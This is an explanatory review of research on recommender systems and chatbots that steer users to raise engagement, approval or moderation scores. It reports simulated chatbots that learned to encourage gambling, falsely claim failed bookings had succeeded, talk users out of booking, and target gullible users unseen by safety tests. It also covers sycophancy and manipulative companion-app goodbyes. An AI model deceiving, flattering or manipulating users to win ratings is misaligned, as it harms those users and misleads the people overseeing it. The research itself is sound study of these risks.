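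Under this rule, a system can gain clicks overall by first showing articles the user is less likely to click. Suppose the factor is always 1.1 (an invented value). Showing the strong left user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 expected clicks, but it raises the chance of a click on each later left-wing article from 40 to 44 percent. The expected total is therefore higher if at least eight recommendations remain. Seven right-wing articles in a row would raise that chance to the 75 percent cap. A session of seven right-wing articles followed by 23 left-wing ones would bring in about 18 clicks, compared with 12 for 30 left-wing articles.

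With left-wing users, the trained recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session showing left-wing and centrist articles, which let it identify the user. It spent the second quarter showing mostly right-wing articles, even though they got few clicks, and the second half showing mostly left-wing ones. With right-wing users, it followed the same pattern with left and right swapped. The same three phases appeared with four users it had not been trained on.

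The centrist user serves as a control because the polarization rule doesn't apply to them. The recommender stayed close to this user's initial tastes and took no detour, so its detours with other users weren't just random exploration.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also built a simple baseline that recommends at random for the first third of the session and then sticks with whichever source has done best so far. It earned similar rewards to the Q-learning recommender. They find this worrying because that recommender learned the polarizing strategy every time they retrained it, even though a less manipulative one was nearly as good. But the baseline also polarizes people by accident, because it shows them opposing articles during its random phase. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much reward a recommender could earn without polarizing anyone.

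The simulation uses plain Q-learning because, unlike the neural-network versions used in industry, it provably converges on the best strategy. The result therefore shows the best strategy in this small simulated world, but not whether a commercial system would find it. The simulation also assumes that every exposure to opposing views makes users more polarized on average, whereas the research that inspired this rule found only that such exposure can do so.

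### Estimating preference change from logs

Carroll and colleagues approached the problem from the position of a company that wants to know, before it releases a new feed, how the feed would change people. The company can't observe preferences, but it has logs of what older feeds showed and what users chose. The method has three steps:

- Train a neural network to estimate a user's next preferences from their history. Since nobody can check those estimates directly, the training uses an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices, and rewards estimates that predict the choices in the logs.
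- Let the new feed pick what to show next, and use the estimated preferences to simulate what the user would choose.
- Add that simulated choice to the history and repeat, which gives a forecast of the user's preferences many steps ahead.

The company then needs a way to judge the forecast. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define good and bad changes. They name some *safe shifts*, changes they are willing to trust as harmless, and measure how far the feed's effect departs from them:

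D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · sₜ]

Here xₜ is the item the user picks at step *t*, uₜ represents the user's preferences under the new feed, and sₜ represents the preferences the user would have had under a safe shift. Each product measures how much a user with those preferences values the item, and E takes the average. D is large when users value the items they pick only because the feed has changed their preferences.

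They used two baselines for s. The first is the preferences people started with, so any change of mind would count as suspect. The second is the preferences people would develop under a feed that picks items at random, as a stand-in for having no recommender. This is only an approximation, because a random feed still influences people.

To test this, the researchers needed to know users' true preferences, so they simulated the users. The table shows the total value of what users chose under four feeds, measured against three sets of preferences.

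| Feed | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under a random feed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon feed gets the most engagement, but its users end up choosing things that would have been worthless to them at the start. On the sum of the three measures, it does 35 percent worse than the myopic feed, which does 40 percent worse than the long-horizon feed with a penalty for unsafe shifts. Measured from initial preferences, D is about 7.6 for the long-horizon feed and 3.7 for the myopic one. It is −0.9 for the penalized long-horizon feed, meaning that its choices would have suited users slightly better before they changed. Because D can be negative, it is not a distance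 in the ordinary sense.

It is not very surprising that the penalized feed came first, because its training maximized the three measures that make up the sum. The gap between the two unpenalized feeds is more informative, because neither was trained on that sum. The penalty reduced the long-horizon feed's engagement by about 30 percent. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that sells advertising might disagree.

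A real company would have to rely on estimated preferences. The method predicted users' next preferences almost as well as a calculation that used the true rules, and it ranked the feeds correctly. But for an unpenalized long-horizon feed trained on simulated users, the estimated sum was 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. For the penalized version, the estimate was 15.15 and the true figure was 15.52. The largest overestimate was for the feed that did the most damage, where a safety check most needs to be accurate.

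The simulated users also behave more predictably when their tastes fall in either of two regions, which creates an incentive for a feed to steer them there. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setup in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate users, and that not all real settings will be like this.

Researchers now have the data to build much larger models of users. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) starts from 636 million engagement events by 2.5 million people. It trains a language model to predict from a user's history whether they will like, share, favorite, dislike or comment on the next item. The model learns to write a short analysis of the user's tastes before it predicts, but the formula for D needs numerical preferences rather than text. Carroll and colleagues had foreseen this trade-off.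 Predicting behavior alone requires no assumptions about how people choose, but it gives no estimate of what they want.

### Chatbots trained on simulated ratings

Chatbot users can rate an answer with a thumbs up or down, which is more direct feedback than a click. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a language model trains on such ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model. Other language models played the users and scored the conversations from 1 to 10. Training then reinforced the top sixteenth of conversations, discouraged the bottom sixteenth, and repeated the process with the updated model.

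| Setting | Simulated user | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to give in to a habit such as gambling, and rewards approval | To encourage the habit |
| Booking help | Wants a ticket, and can't see that the booking tool has failed | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Action advice | Is unsure about trying something harmful, and enjoys it if they do | To leave out the risks |
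| Political questions | Rewards agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit asks whether it would be all right to take medication from work and sell it. The trained chatbot calls the plan clever and advises her to keep an eye on the inventory. Williams and colleagues saw a similar change in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, more than three times the size of the Llama model.

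Only some of this behavior is steering. In the therapy setting, the chatbot replies once and the user rates the reply, so the user has no time to change. The chatbot learned to give the user what they already rewarded, which is harmful. Action advice is a clearer case of steering, because the chatbot makes people more likely to do the harmful thing and their later ratings go up as a result. Another is persuading someone to give up on a trip so that the failed booking never comes up.

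Williams and colleagues call all of it *feedback gaming* and keep "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes in what people want. They tried interactions of up to ten steps, where such changes might matter more, but training became too unstable to produce significantly more harm than one or two steps did.

In the therapy setting, the researchers gave the chatbot notes about each user and made only some users gullible, while the rest preferred honest advice. Even when just 2 percent were gullible, the chatbot learned to encourage bad habits in those users and to advise everyone else properly. This version scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Behavior directed at one user in fifty barely changes an average over many ordinary conversations.

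The remedies worked less well than the team expected. Adding conventional safety data, up to 75 percent of the training material, did little to reduce the harmful behavior. It did improve scores on the standard tests, which made the model look safer than it was.

The other remedy used GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions tested was clearly best. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead. The filter missed much of this, even though it had access to the failed bookings and explicit instructions that hiding an error counts as deception. A customer who has lost interest in a trip has nothing to complain about, whereas an outright lie would probably have come to light when the customer had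 no ticket.

The team also had a trained therapy chatbot write out its reasoning before it answered. In that reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful advice as for the user's own good. Written reasoning doesn't necessarily reflect how a model arrives at its answer, so it is weak evidence of intent. But the results suggest that asking the model to think first is not much of a safeguard.

### How much the researchers wrote in

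The usual objection to these studies is that the researchers built in the result, and this is partly true of the chatbot experiments. In the instructions for simulating a gullible overspender, the user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". The booking tool fails every time, and the chatbot is told in its instructions that users won't know about an error unless it mentions one. The experiments therefore can't show how often real people would reward bad advice or fall for a lie.

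The researchers never told the chatbot which users would reward harm, but it learned to identify them from slight cues. In one variation, the notes on gullible users mentioned a fondness for red, and the notes on the others mentioned a fondness for blue. The chatbot learned to target the red group faster than it had learned to target users whose notes described them as gullible, possibly because that description had made it more careful. In another variation, both groups opened with identical messages, so the chatbot had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gullible users and 20 percent with the others. Half the users in these variations were gullible, which makes the task easier than when only 2 percent are.

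The older simulations also combine user behavior that the researchers assumed with results that came from training. Krueger and colleagues built in readers who could change, but those readers changed more when an outer loop chose among recommenders. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the rule for how users polarize, but the algorithm learned on its own to profile users first. These results support the conditional claim that if users respond in these ways, some common training methods will exploit those responses. Williams and colleagues add that only a small minority of users needs to respond this way, which is a fair point as long as what those users tell the chatbot reveals that they are susceptible.

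A later study, *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), left more of the users' reactions unscripted. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who chose between competing messages, and training reinforced the winning messages. The audience had no rule to reward falsehoods. Harmful content still increased in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm, including when the models were instructed to stay truthful.

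The percentage changes in the paper sound more dramatic than the underlying rates. The share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose by 188.6 percent, from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of posts. In Llama's posts, it fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent.

The link between harm and success is also weaker than the title suggests. With one training method, the share of Qwen's sales pitches that were misleading rose from 0.9 to 1.4 percent, and its sales barely improved. With another, Llama's pitches beat those of the untrained model about 56 percent of the time, while the share that were misleading rose only from 2.3 to 2.6 percent. That small increase can't explain a lead of that size, so most of the lead must have come from other changes in the writing.

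El and Zou then showed Llama's pitches to real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 percent. The simulated audience had preferred it at almost the same rate, 55.9 percent. The simulation therefore predicted real people's preferences well for a simple choice between two product descriptions. This does not show that real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging their gambling, or that their tastes would shift over months of use.

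Studies with human participants can get closer to real use than simulations can. Akbulut and colleagues studied people in the United States, Britain and India on questions of public policy, finance and health, and attached real stakes to some of the decisions. But they measured the effects of an existing model and did not train one on the participants' reactions. Williams and colleagues did not train on real users' reactions either. They explain that this would mean repeatedly releasing new versions of a chatbot that might be learning to manipulate people, which would be expensive and, in a setting like therapy, hard to defend.

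## Experiments and usage data on feeds and chatbots

Researchers can also study real users by paying people to switch their feeds on or off, rearranging the posts they see in their browsers, or counting what happens in ordinary chatbot conversations. Most of this work measures whether a system changes people, but that influence is steering only if it raises the system's score. Fewer studies check whether the change lasts, and hardly any can measure its effect on the score, because the company owns the score and most of the data behind it.

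### Switching a feed off and on

For several years the best-known evidence came from the 2020 US election. Andrew Guess and a large team of academics worked with Meta to replace some Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. According to Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, the political content in these users' feeds changed substantially and they engaged less with the platforms, but the team detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes.

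Critics objected that Meta was running emergency changes to its ranking around the election, so the experiment didn't compare a chronological feed with the usual algorithm. If those changes had already pushed down the most inflammatory posts, a chronological feed had less to improve on. The experiment still measured the feed people had that autumn, but it is weaker evidence about an ordinary month. It also couldn't measure the effect of writers learning which posts an algorithm promotes, since people on both kinds of feed would then read posts written to rank well.

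Gauthier and colleagues suspected instead that a feed has its political effect early and that switching it off later doesn't undo that effect. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, so the team could run an experiment without the company's help. They paid 4,965 American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Roughly three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed, the default. Some users therefore switched the algorithm on, some switched it off, and the rest kept the feed they had.

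The table gives the effect of each switch in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers normally vary. Positive numbers mean more engagement or more conservative views.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Objecting to the investigations of Donald Trump | +0.08 | 0.00 |
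| Pro-Kremlin views on Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news questions combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off were. People who switched it on were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The changes were concentrated among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this properly.

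Sample size doesn't explain why switching the algorithmic feed on had a significant effect and switching it off did not. The group that started on the algorithmic feed was about three times as large as the other, so its results are more precise. If switching off had simply reversed the effect of switching on, the combined measure would have fallen by 0.12. Instead, it rose by 0.02, with a margin of error of about 0.05.

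Changes in which accounts people followed explain some of this. People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative accounts, particularly those of conservative activists, and those accounts then appear in a chronological feed too. At the end of the study, the share of posts from conservative accounts in a chronological feed would have been 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched the algorithm on. People who switched it off kept following the same sorts of accounts, so they still saw much of what the algorithm had introduced them to.

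That account is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly, because nobody switched the algorithm on and then off again. Few people changed which accounts they followed. The share following any conservative account was 11.7 percent among those who switched the algorithm on and 8.0 percent among those who didn't. The asymmetry could also arise because people on the chronological feed had deliberately chosen it, and they may react differently to an algorithm from people who accepted the default. It remained after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits, but they acknowledge that they couldn't adjust for traits such as a desire for control.

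The study is good evidence of influence, and decent evidence that the influence lasts. It is much less clear whether that influence served X's objective. Engagement and conservative views rose together, as they would if the feed were steering people, but the algorithm also showed more entertainment and picked posts with several times as many likes, which alone could explain the extra engagement. Steering would require people to use X more because their politics had moved, and the experiment can't isolate that effect. Gauthier and colleagues also note that the effects depend on the preferences of the platform's owner. An owner who wants certain opinions to spread might promote them even if doing so reduced engagement.

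### Reranking hostile posts

Neither switch on X changed *affective polarization* (how coldly people feel toward the other party). *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a more targeted intervention that did, using a browser extension that reordered people's X feeds as they loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as partisan animosity or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged any post with at least four.

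The experiment ran for ten days during the 2024 election campaign, with 1,256 participants. The extension changed nothing for the first three days. Over the next seven, it pushed flagged posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another. Two control groups kept their normal feeds.

After one week, people who saw fewer flagged posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees cooler. Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of these changes to roughly three years of the long-run rise in American partisan animosity. Both estimates are uncertain, with margins of error that run from almost nothing to more than 4 degrees. About three quarters of participants reported no impact on their experience of X. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that users basically couldn't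 notice the reranking.

It is unclear how long the effect lasts, because the final survey came the day after the experiment ended. The emotional effects seem to have been brief. When a question appeared inside the feed, people reported anger about 5 points higher or lower, again out of 100, but the later survey showed no significant difference in emotions.

The engagement results matter most for steering. The extra hostility had no significant effect on how often people visited, how long they stayed, or how much they posted, liked or reposted. I'd be careful with that finding, because the study didn't measure reposts very precisely. The repost rate was 1.07 percent in the group that saw more flagged posts and 0.52 percent in its control group, yet even that twofold difference was not statistically significant. Still, flagged posts drew no more engagement than other political posts did, which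 is some evidence against the idea that hostility increases engagement.

Political posts as a whole drew more engagement than non-political ones. Piccardi and colleagues infer that a feed built to maximize engagement is probably already amplifying hostile posts. If so, people may grow colder toward the other party as a side effect of seeing more politics in their feeds, without that coldness increasing engagement.

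### What people click and what they say they want

A feed can also fill up with angry posts because people click on them, even if nobody changes. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether Twitter was giving people what they wanted or only what they reacted to. For each of 806 users in February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users rated all the tweets in mixed order, without being told which list each one came from.

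The engagement ranking selected tweets that were angrier (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostile to the other political side (by 0.24). Users said these tweets made them feel worse about that side. Overall, they wanted to see the algorithm's selections very slightly more than the latest tweets (0.06), but they wanted its political selections less (−0.18). In Twitter's internal tests, the engagement ranking had made people spend more time on the site.

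This is a real problem, but it looks more like learning than steering. The ranking closely matched how people already behave, including in ways they don't endorse when asked. Milli and colleagues collected data at only one point in time, so they couldn't see whether months of such a feed would change anyone's taste in tweets, and they warn that the shifts in feeling might not persist.

They also tried ranking the same tweets by what users said they wanted. This feed was less angry and less partisan, largely because it showed fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility toward the user's own side fell, while hostility toward the opposing side stayed about the same. With only about twenty tweets per person to rank, there may have been few civil ones from the other side. Even so, a feed that follows people's stated wishes could show them less from people they disagree with.

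### Users who train their feeds

Users also influence recommenders. Sarah Cen and colleagues found experimentally that people change what they click to shape what a recommender shows them later. For example, someone might skip a celebrity video they would enjoy because they don't want a week of celebrity videos.

This makes usage data harder to interpret. If a person stops clicking on gossip, the feed may have changed their taste, or they may like gossip as much as ever and be avoiding it to control what the feed shows them, and the logs would look the same in either case. A method that estimates preferences from clicks, like the one Carroll and colleagues proposed for forecasting preference shifts, would have to assume that people choose what they like in the moment, which isn't true of users who click to manage their feed. These users have still changed their behavior because of the system,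 and a company might well benefit from more consistent clicks, but it would be odd to say that their preferences had shifted.

Follow lists are similarly ambiguous. Milli and colleagues used the accounts people follow as a sign of what they had deliberately chosen, but noted that an algorithm also influences whom people follow over time. The X experiment later found this effect.

Chatbot users also try to manage their systems, usually by asking them to behave differently. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examined 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. People described giving ChatGPT a sterner persona, wording requests as commands, and presenting their own work as someone else's to see what it would say. They were trying to avoid *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to flatter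 people and agree with them at the expense of accuracy.

### Ratings and the GPT-4o update

Sycophancy became a public issue in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. Users complained that the new version praised and validated almost anything, and OpenAI withdrew it. The company partly blamed its use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward in training. People often give a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees with them.

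Sycophancy was a known problem at the time, but it "was not treated as a launch-blocking safety concern", according to OpenAI's postmortem, quoted in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026).

In this episode, OpenAI described a milder version of what Williams and colleagues had simulated, but in a product with real users. The account is a company's diagnosis of its own mistake, not a controlled experiment, and a model update changes many things at once. The episode is also not a clear case of steering, because it does not establish that the update made people like flattery more.

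The flattery was also crude enough for people to notice. Noshin and colleagues found that users detected it by comparing ChatGPT with other chatbots, giving it bad business ideas, or asking the same question in two ways and getting opposite answers. Their memories weren't always reliable. One user recalled the April release of GPT-4o as objective and the versions after May as sycophantic, which is hard to reconcile with the rollback.

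People dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought out affirming answers and said they helped. About 9.5 percent of the discussion expressed serious concern about sycophancy, and about 1.4 percent concerned addiction. The researchers estimated these figures from word lists, in a collection they had built by searching for sycophancy-related terms, so the figures don't show what share of ChatGPT users have either problem. Complaints are also a poor warning sign if the people most affected like the product best.

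### Disempowering conversations with Claude

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, looked for this kind of harm on a much larger scale. Its 2026 analysis covered about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. An automated system removed purely technical chats, and Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest for *disempowerment potential*, meaning the risk that a conversation would distort someone's beliefs, shift their value judgments away from the values they really hold, or lead them to act against those values. Anthropic checked the ratings against human judgments.

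| What Claude might distort | Typical pattern | Severe cases | User ratings after apparent action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Confirming a speculative theory | 1 in 1,300 | Still favorable |
| Value judgments | Declaring a partner "toxic" | 1 in 2,100 | Below average |
| Actions | Writing a complete message to an ex-partner | 1 in 6,000 | Below average |

Those rates are low, but they imply roughly 1,150 conversations in the sample with severe potential to distort beliefs. Mild cases were far more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. Almost no conversations about software development had disempowerment potential, compared with about 9.5 percent of those about relationships and lifestyle.

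Anthropic also measured four *amplifying factors*, which don't count as disempowerment but might make it more likely. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations. Severe attachment to Claude appeared in 1 in 1,200, dependence on it for daily life in 1 in 2,500, and treating it as an ultimate authority in 1 in 3,900. Greater severity in each of the four factors predicted more severe disempowerment potential.

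Users typically asked for the guidance they got, with questions like "what should I do?", and accepted it with little resistance. Anthropic describes people handing over their judgment and Claude going along with it, which doesn't look much like a chatbot pressuring people.

In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more thumbs-up than average, for all three kinds of distortion. But approval was below average when the conversation contained signs that the user had acted on a distorted value judgment or had sent a message Claude wrote. Some users wrote that they should have listened to their intuition.

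A company that trained a chatbot on the early ratings would therefore be rewarding conversations that some users later regret. Waiting for later ratings would help with values and actions, but not with beliefs. People who seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it kept rating their conversations favorably, even though some of them lost money or damaged relationships as a result. The conversation may have changed the person giving the rating, in which case the score is higher partly because that person is now wrong. Of all the findings from ordinary chatbot use, this comes closest to steering, but Anthropic's analysis doesn't establish that Claude behaves this way because of ratings.

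The evidence has other weak points. Anthropic mostly measured the potential for disempowerment and couldn't confirm harm. People who rate conversations aren't typical users, and they tend to rate when something went very well or very badly. Disempowerment potential rose in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, even though newer Claude models were less sycophantic. Anthropic can't tell whether it rose because the models, the users or their rating habits changed.

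### Goodbyes and growing reliance

A user saying goodbye is the most basic disruption for a system scored on how long people use it. De Freitas and colleagues (2025) studied how companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, respond to goodbyes. They found apps that responded with emotionally manipulative messages. In experiments, such messages kept people in the conversation longer.

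This fits the definition of steering better than anything in the feed experiments, because the message changes the user's decision to leave and the extra minutes count directly toward the score.

It doesn't establish a lasting gain for the app. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people each chat for 20 minutes a day, and a clingy goodbye adds one minute to each chat. Total time rises from 2,000 minutes to 2,100. If the clinginess then drives five people away for good, the total falls to 1,995, which is less than the app had without the clingy goodbyes. A short A/B test would probably record the extra minutes and miss most of the departures.

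Habits that build up over months are harder to study. Vecchione and colleagues used interviews and focus groups to study 18 Americans who already used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. Eight participants also kept a diary for four weeks. Most had started with practical tasks such as drafting emails and moved on to personal matters without noticing. One realized this only when they wondered, "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?" Several worried about dependence but kept using the chatbots.

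Vecchione and colleagues attribute part of this to design, including constant availability, automatic validation and the lack of any natural stopping point. The participants' own explanations often began with their circumstances. One had given up therapy because of the cost, another couldn't afford even a discounted rate, and a third, who worked remotely and saw few people, used Claude as a "pseudo friend". They also described real benefits, such as help in putting feelings into words. The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of having no alternative. A retention score can't either, since it rises by the same amount whether somebody comes back because they are hooked or because the waiting list for a therapist is months long.

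### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The best test so far of gradual influence by a chatbot found very little effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

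Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no policy question, these shifts are equivalent to about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

Some of the 21 points would probably fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a study of persuasion on British political issues, 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. At that rate, 21 points would shrink to 8 or 9, which is still far more than 1. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that open persuasion in AI conversations also had sizable effects on political behavior.

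The obvious reason for the gap is that an open persuasion experiment makes people sit through an argument, while the covert chatbot could argue only when its subject came up, and most people don't often discuss economic policy with a chatbot. A real chatbot with a hidden agenda would face the same problem, so this isn't a flaw in the experiment. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger of chatbots, since a chatbot can't force anyone into a debate. The covert chatbot's small effect over two months is evidence against the claim that chatbots are slowly reshaping their users' politics.

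Some weak evidence points the other way. In *When LLMs Manipulate*, Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026) gave 120 people manipulative and neutral chatbot answers and report effects that lasted a week, especially when the chatbot appealed to authority. Their main outcomes are composite indexes, and they give two different correlations, 0.71 and 0.90, for what appears to be the same relationship. Their index of persistence after a week was 0.61 for appeals to authority but still 0.32 for the neutral answers, which contained no manipulation whose effects could persist. It would be unwise to weigh this study against a field experiment with more than 3,000 people.

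The covert persuasion result leaves a good deal open, partly because the chatbot argued against what people believed. A chatbot trained to win approval would support their beliefs instead, as GPT-4o did, and the worst cases in Anthropic's data involved Claude confirming ideas users already had. The experiment didn't test whether a chatbot can strengthen a belief someone already likes, which may be much easier than reversing one.

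An average can also hide a susceptible minority, as it did when simulated chatbots targeted 2 percent of users. If 2 percent of people in this experiment had moved by 50 points and everyone else had not moved, the average shift would still be 1 point. There is no particular reason to think that happened, but severe cases were concentrated among vulnerable Claude users, which is a reason to look at the extremes as well as the mean.

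The biggest gap in the evidence concerns how people form habits of use and how they stop. A system scored on retention does better when people return to the app or stay longer, even if their views on economic policy don't change, and every visit is another opportunity to encourage this. The covert chatbot could influence people only when one topic came up, whereas a farewell message can do so at the end of every conversation. Velez and colleagues measured opinions, so their result can't settle whether eight weeks with a chatbot trained to keep people talking would leave them less able, or less willing, to stop.

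## Evidence from content moderation

Content moderation offers some of the clearest evidence about systems that aim for few incidents. A platform that wants fewer rule-breaking posts can remove them or get people to stop writing them. Getting people to stop is steering, usually deliberate and often done for good reasons. Platforms act on individual posts at known times and record what the writers do next, so researchers can measure how their behavior changes.

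How people respond depends partly on what they can see. The table compares four methods used by Facebook, Twitter and the gaming platform Roblox.

| Method | What the author sees | What other users see | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (Facebook) | A warning | Nothing | Comments that Facebook later hides or deletes |
| Hiding (Facebook) | No warning | The comment, if they choose to show all comments | Comments that Facebook later hides or deletes |
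| Prompt before posting (Twitter) | The draft, with a choice to edit, delete or send | Whatever the author sends | Replies that Twitter's software rates as offensive |
| Rewording (Roblox) | What language broke the rules | A cleaned-up message and a notice | A violation, but no blocked-out message |

### Deleting and hiding

Facebook scores each comment from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to break its rules on violence and incitement. It hides comments that score above one threshold, and it deletes comments that score above a higher one and warns the people who wrote them. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) measured what people did after these actions, using 412 million comments by American adults from the summer of 2022. Cheng worked for Facebook's owner, Meta.

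Leaving threats online at random would be hard to defend, so the researchers used a *regression discontinuity*, which compares cases just above and just below a cutoff. Comments this close to the deletion cutoff are much alike, so later differences between users whose comments were deleted and users whose comments stayed up probably come from the deletion.

In the week after a first deletion, people wrote about 4.6 fewer comments and posts, compared with an average of 13 for people just below the threshold. Facebook also hid or deleted 0.12 fewer of their comments, compared with an average of 0.23. Rule-breaking fell by about half and activity by about a third, so much of the first week's improvement came from people writing less.

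Over four weeks, the fall in rule-breaking was still statistically significant, at 0.19 fewer interventions per person, but the fall in activity was not. The researchers conclude that deletion deterred people from breaking the rules but not from commenting. That is probably right, although the four-week estimate for activity ranges from 10 fewer comments to 6 more, so a lasting drop in commenting is still possible.

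In threads with 20 or fewer comments, deleting a comment also prevented about 0.9 later interventions against people other than its author. These people probably had one less provocation to answer. They weren't learning from someone else's punishment, because Facebook leaves no sign that it has deleted a comment.

Hiding comments had no detectable effect on later behavior, which makes sense if authors don't know their comments were hidden. But the researchers could test hiding only at the threshold Facebook had chosen, and it might have a different effect on more serious violations.

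In all of these results, rule-breaking means whatever Facebook later hid or deleted. Someone who learned to word threats in ways the software missed would therefore appear to have stopped breaking the rules.

Reducing a post's reach without telling its author is often called *shadowbanning*, and platforms can do it to people who have broken no rules. In December 2019, the German news site Netzpolitik published internal TikTok rules requiring moderators to limit the reach of videos by people they thought vulnerable to bullying, including people with Down syndrome, autism or facial disfigurements. TikTok admitted the practice, which it described as a temporary response to bullying, and said the approach had been wrong.

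A video that fewer strangers see will probably attract fewer cruel comments, so a policy that limits a video's reach can lower the bullying count without making anyone kinder. The people it is meant to protect lose some of their audience and, if they aren't notified, might conclude that nobody liked their videos.

### Asking people to think again

Twitter tested a more open method in early 2021. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) describes the six-week experiment, which randomly divided 219,052 users into two groups. When people in one group tried to send a reply that Twitter's software rated as offensive, a prompt asked whether they wanted to review it first. All three researchers worked for Twitter at the time.

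People sent 69 percent of these replies anyway, canceled 9 percent and revised 22 percent. The prompted group sent 6.4 percent fewer offensive replies overall, with no significant change in its total number of replies. The effect also went beyond the prompted messages, as 8,232 people in the prompted group drafted at least five offensive replies, compared with 9,450 in the other group. This is good evidence that a platform can reduce abuse a little without making people talk less.

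In a sample of 100 revisions, only 37 made the reply less offensive. Another 23 changed nothing of substance, 3 made the reply worse, and 18 just disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks. Twitter used the same software to trigger the prompts and to count offensive replies, so any disguised swear word that the software missed would have counted as an improvement.

Reddit has tried a stricter version in which volunteer moderators write rules that run while someone drafts a post. A rule might block any title that doesn't end in a question mark. In *Post Guidance for Online Communities*, Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (2024) tested the tool on 97,616 users in 33 communities. People with the tool submitted 13 percent fewer posts, but the number of posts still up after 72 hours rose by 5.8 percent. Automatic removals fell by 34.9 percent.

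More posts survived and moderators had less to review, but people also started 5.7 percent fewer posts. The removal count falls by the same amount whether someone fixes a post or gives up on it. Some of the missing posts were surely spam, but others may have been reasonable questions from people who couldn't work out what the rule required.

An intervention that makes people more likely to follow rules can still increase the total number of violations if it also increases participation. In 2016, Reddit's science discussion community displayed its rules at the top of some discussions and not others. Matias (2016), in *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation*, reports on 2,190 of these discussions, with 18,264 newcomer comments. Displaying the rules increased newcomers' comments by 70 percent on average and made each comment 8 percentage points more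 likely to follow the rules.

Moderators had removed about 52 percent of newcomers' comments in the previous month, so a discussion with 100 newcomer comments would have 52 removals. Displaying the rules would raise the number of newcomer comments to about 170 and lower the removal rate to 44 percent, resulting in about 75 removals. Acceptable comments would roughly double, from 48 to 95, but a community that counted only removals would think the rules had backfired.

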